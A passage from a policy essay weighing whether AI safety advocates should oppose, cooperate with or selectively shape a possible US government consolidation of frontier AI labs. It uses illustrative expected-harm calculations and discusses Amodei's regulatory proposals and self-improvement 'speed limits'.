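If the government merges the labs, it may exclude people who campaigned against the project when it chooses its safety advisers. A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that opposition lowers the chance of consolidation from 50% to 45%. Let *H* be the extra harm from a state project that advocates have helped to shape, compared with no consolidation. Let *L* be the further harm if the project goes ahead without their help.

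If advocates cooperate, the expected harm is 0.50 × *H*. If they oppose the project, it is 0.45 × (*H* + *L*). Opposition therefore gains 0.05 × *H* and costs 0.45 × *L*, so:

**Opposition pays only if *H* is more than nine times *L*.**

For example, suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% under the alternative and 15% under a project that advocates helped to design, which makes *H* 5 percentage points. If the project would be 1 point more dangerous without their help, opposition lowers the expected risk by 0.25 points but raises it by 0.45, so they should cooperate. If the project would be only half a point more dangerous, the increase is 0.225 points and opposition is narrowly better.

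Other assumptions give very different thresholds:

| Assumption | Chance of consolidation without and with opposition | Opposition pays if *H* is more than |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 50% and 45% | 9 × *L* |
| Advocates have more political influence | 50% and 40% | 4 × *L* |
| Advocates have almost no political influence | 50% and 49% | 49 × *L* |
| Consolidation is unlikely anyway | 10% and 5% | 1 × *L* |
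| Consolidation is nearly certain | 95% and 90% | 18 × *L* |
| Opponents keep half their influence over the project | 50% and 45% | 4.5 × *L* |

Opposition has the smallest downside when consolidation is unlikely, because advocates will rarely need the influence they gave up by opposing it. But lowering the probability of consolidation from 10% to 5% means preventing it in half the cases where it would otherwise happen, which is a lot to expect of a small movement.

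*H* and *L* are also linked, because both depend on whether officials would listen to safety advice. If officials would ignore such advice from anyone, their project would be dangerous and advocates would have little influence to lose, so *H* would be large and *L* small. If officials would listen, *H* would be smaller and *L* larger. Much of the disagreement about tactics is therefore about what kind of people would be in charge. An advocate who assumes the worst possible project when estimating *H* and receptive officials when estimating *L* is making incompatible assumptions.

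The dispute over Claude suggests that some officials would punish opponents, since the Department of War tried to cut Anthropic off from military work after the company refused a contract term. But other parts of the government were reportedly starting to use Anthropic's newest model a month later. Opposition can also increase influence. If several hundred researchers said they would join a merged project only if independent inspectors could halt its training runs, officials who needed those researchers might accept the condition. *L* would then be negative, and opposition would be worthwhile even if *H* were small.

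The calculation leaves out the effect of opposition on regulation. Free-market groups are obvious allies against public ownership, but they also dislike licensing and mandatory reviews. Suppose that campaigning alongside them made binding safety rules 5 percentage points less likely in the 55% of cases where the labs stayed separate. If the lack of rules did as much harm as *H*, this would add expected harm of 0.55 × 0.05 × *H*, or 0.0275 × *H*. That is more than half of the gain from opposition, and *H* would now have to be more than 20 times *L* for opposition to do more good than harm.

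Cooperation also carries a risk. A detailed plan for a safe state project might persuade a hesitant president that a merger was practical, and the president could then drop the safety measures. If publishing such a plan raised the chance of consolidation from 50% to 52%, the plan would have to reduce the project's expected harm by about 4% to offset that increase. Some advocates will think this is easy to achieve, but others will doubt that a government in a hurry would follow the plan at all.

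### Asking the state to regulate but not to own

Many advocates who oppose a takeover still want the government to test models, block dangerous ones and slow training. Critics can reasonably ask whether a government with those powers would already control the labs. Amodei's proposals are a good test case for this question, because he has asked for more regulation in each of his recent essays while running a private company.

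Until 2026 Anthropic mostly asked for laws requiring companies to disclose their safety practices and test results. Amodei explains in his June essay that nobody knew then what form the dangers would take, so detailed rules might have created pointless work while missing the real risks. He now thinks the dangers are clear enough for mandatory testing, but he would let the government block releases only over four kinds of risk and with protections against political favouritism. He leaves room for tougher measures later.

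In the same essay, Amodei proposes limits on the government's own use of AI. He would ban fully autonomous weapons inside the United States and stop agencies from buying bulk data about Americans for mass analysis. Anyone facing regulatory or legal action would have access to AI at least as capable as the AI the government used against them. He worries that AI is becoming too powerful to entrust fully to either governments or companies.

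In September, Anthropic's CEO said it had always been "very strange" that a private company was building this technology. Rupar (2026) quotes him as adding that the government and the public need "a stake", and that this is why Anthropic has supported regulation. He seems to have meant a say in decisions, not shares. Bolt (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Says He’s 'Uncomfortable' With AI Being Built by Private Companies*, likewise describes him as preferring joint governance to control by the government alone.

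Amodei's November essay outlines a federal law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and wider measures to pace development (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). States could go further in most areas. Amodei still rejects a general pause because he thinks authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from the technology, and believes that companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

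The speed limit would stop a company from immediately using a new frontier model to improve its successors. Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic adopted one of 14 days. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) connects the gap to pressure from investors. Anthropic calls the shorter wait an experiment and may extend it. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares the industry to a car doing 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and argues that the car needs to stop, while Amodei is offering to slow down to 85.

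Häggström supposes that six more generations of Claude might follow once self-improvement takes off. Waits of 14 days would then add at most 84 days in total, while waits of 60 to 90 days would add about 12 to 18 months. The longer waits could provide much of the extra time for alignment research that Amodei wanted in September. Anthropic's choice of the shorter wait supports his case for a legal requirement, though supporters of a state project can cite it too.

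### Whether warnings invite nationalization

Sacks thinks AI executives have encouraged demands for public ownership by talking about the technology's enormous risks without explaining its benefits. Ma reports that Sacks joked about almost supporting Senator Sanders's bill as a "stupidity tax" on them. He specifically criticized Altman and Amodei for predicting mass unemployment, and said they had begun to withdraw those predictions after damaging public trust. He also thinks nationalization would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" that has already begun.

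Advocates who fear a state project may make it more likely by describing the danger of AI honestly. If a company tells the public that its product might kill everyone, many people will ask why a company should be allowed to make it. Ackerman, for example, used warnings from current and former Anthropic staff to argue for government seizure.

Amodei rejects the idea that AI needs better marketing. In his June essay, he argues that people worry about AI because its risks are real, and that their concern is a sign of democratic accountability working. This is a good answer to the suggestion that executives should keep quiet, but it doesn't show that Sacks is wrong about the effect of their warnings, because a true warning can still lead to bad policy.

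Advocates also can't easily avoid building support for nationalization by saying less about the risks, since the same evidence that might persuade Congress to regulate the labs persuades others to support nationalizing them. They can, however, say what they want the government to do. Otherwise their audience is left to choose a remedy, and nationalization is the easiest to explain.

### The power to forbid and the power to command

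A regulator can stop a company from doing one thing without being able to make it do another. The Federal Aviation Administration, which Amodei takes as a model, can ground an airliner but can't order Boeing to design a bomber. Strong regulation of this kind has existed for decades without turning into government ownership. The agency's best-known recent failure was too little control. It let Boeing employees do much of the certification of the 737 MAX, and two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

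A speed limit on AI would go further than aviation rules do. Inspectors would have to know which models a lab was using for which research, and officials might decide when a waiting period ended. A lab losing its lead would have a strong reason to please those officials. If they hinted that accepting military work would bring faster approval, they could end up directing what labs do as well as restricting it. Commerce's June letter noted Anthropic's promises to cooperate and then restored some users' access to Mythos 5, which shows how closely permission can be tied to bargaining.

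Congress could reduce this danger by writing the criteria into law, setting deadlines for decisions and letting companies appeal to a court. It could also keep the regulator separate from the departments that buy AI. Congress would find it harder to limit the president's influence over the regulator, because the Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* gave presidents control over the dismissal of independent agencies' leaders. Letting states set stricter rules, as Amodei proposes, would provide some protection if the federal regulator became too lenient, but not if it abused its power to block models.

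Supporters of nationalization can also argue that the United States needs direct control of its labs before it can credibly promise China a slowdown. The government would need to know what the labs were doing and be able to stop them, but it wouldn't necessarily need to own them. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, international inspectors visit private chemical plants, whose owners must follow national laws that implement the treaty. AI training might be harder to inspect than a chemical plant, but public ownership wouldn't make it more visible to Chinese inspectors.

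Strong regulation can stop short of full control, though the separation between the two is less secure than its supporters may hope. The people defending that separation also have a financial interest in it. Karpf points out that when Amodei published his September essay, Anthropic was citing a potential market of $30 trillion and had made a profit for two quarters in a row. Its founders could lose the company in a seizure, while a testing law might cost them little and burden smaller competitors more.

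That is a reason to check Amodei's argument carefully and to give little weight to his confidence that safety and private ownership are compatible, but not to reject the argument. Davidson and Hadshar don't run a lab, and they also think regulation can address much of the danger from racing. Officials who want a state project have their own interests, including larger budgets and more power.

### Opposing only some forms

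Davidson and Hadshar favor spending less effort on the choice between one project and several. Their Forethought piece recommends work that would help under either arrangement, such as better protection for model weights and reliable ways to prevent secret loyalties in AI systems. They also want designs that avoid the worst problems of each. For example, separate labs might need a central body's approval before training a much more capable model.

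In the earlier example, where *H* is 5 points, reducing the chance of consolidation by 5 points gains at most a quarter of a point. Security work that lowered the risk by half a point under both arrangements would gain twice as much, and it wouldn't antagonise the people who might run a state project. This is a reason for most technical researchers to stay out of the campaign, unless they have unusual political influence.

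Good regulation and a good state project would both need competent officials, so a country that could do one well could probably do the other well too. An advocate who has given up on Congress ever passing sensible safety rules should be just as doubtful that it would write a good founding law for a national laboratory.

Advocates can't always avoid taking a position. If Congress votes on a merger of the labs, members will ask advocates whether to support it. Advocates could oppose some forms of consolidation and help improve others. For example, they might fight a classified project under a security agency while telling Congress which conditions would make a civilian laboratory acceptable.

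The calculation supports this approach if a classified project would be more dangerous than a civilian laboratory and less open to advice. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that *H* is 10 points for the classified project and 2 for the civilian laboratory. Suppose also that *L* is 0.5 points for the classified project, which would mostly ignore outsiders, and 2 for the civilian laboratory. Without a campaign, there is a 40% chance of a classified project and a 10% chance of a civilian laboratory.

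- **Opposing both.** If opposition reduces these chances to 36% and 9%, it gains 0.42 points. Lost influence costs 0.36, so the net gain is 0.06.
- **Opposing only the classified project.** If this moves 5 percentage points from the classified project to the civilian laboratory, it gains 0.40 points. Advocates lose influence only over the classified project, at a cost of 0.175, so the net gain is about 0.23.

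Selective opposition does nearly four times as well here, even though consolidation remains just as likely. This result depends on the assumptions that advocates could change a project's form about as easily as they could prevent one, and that the civilian laboratory would stay civilian. The Atomic Energy Commission was a civilian agency, but it built bombs, and a president could accept strict conditions to get a merger through Congress and then try to weaken them. The less likely the laboratory seems to stay civilian, the closer its *H* gets to that of the classified one, and the stronger the case for opposing both.

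Conditions that are hard to reverse would give advocates more protection than promises about how managers will behave. Congress could, for example, keep at least one capable lab outside the project, with its own chips and staff. Some racing would then continue, so an advocate who supports a merger mainly to end it might reject the condition.

Selective opposition is also harder to explain than a simple yes or no, and it could leave advocates without allies. Free-market groups would object to their support for a public laboratory, and supporters of nationalization would object to their conditions. A classified project is the kind a president could most easily start in an emergency, without a public debate or a vote. Advocates who want to influence that decision would have to state their objections beforehand, while researchers at the labs can still openly discuss which kinds of project they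 would refuse to join.
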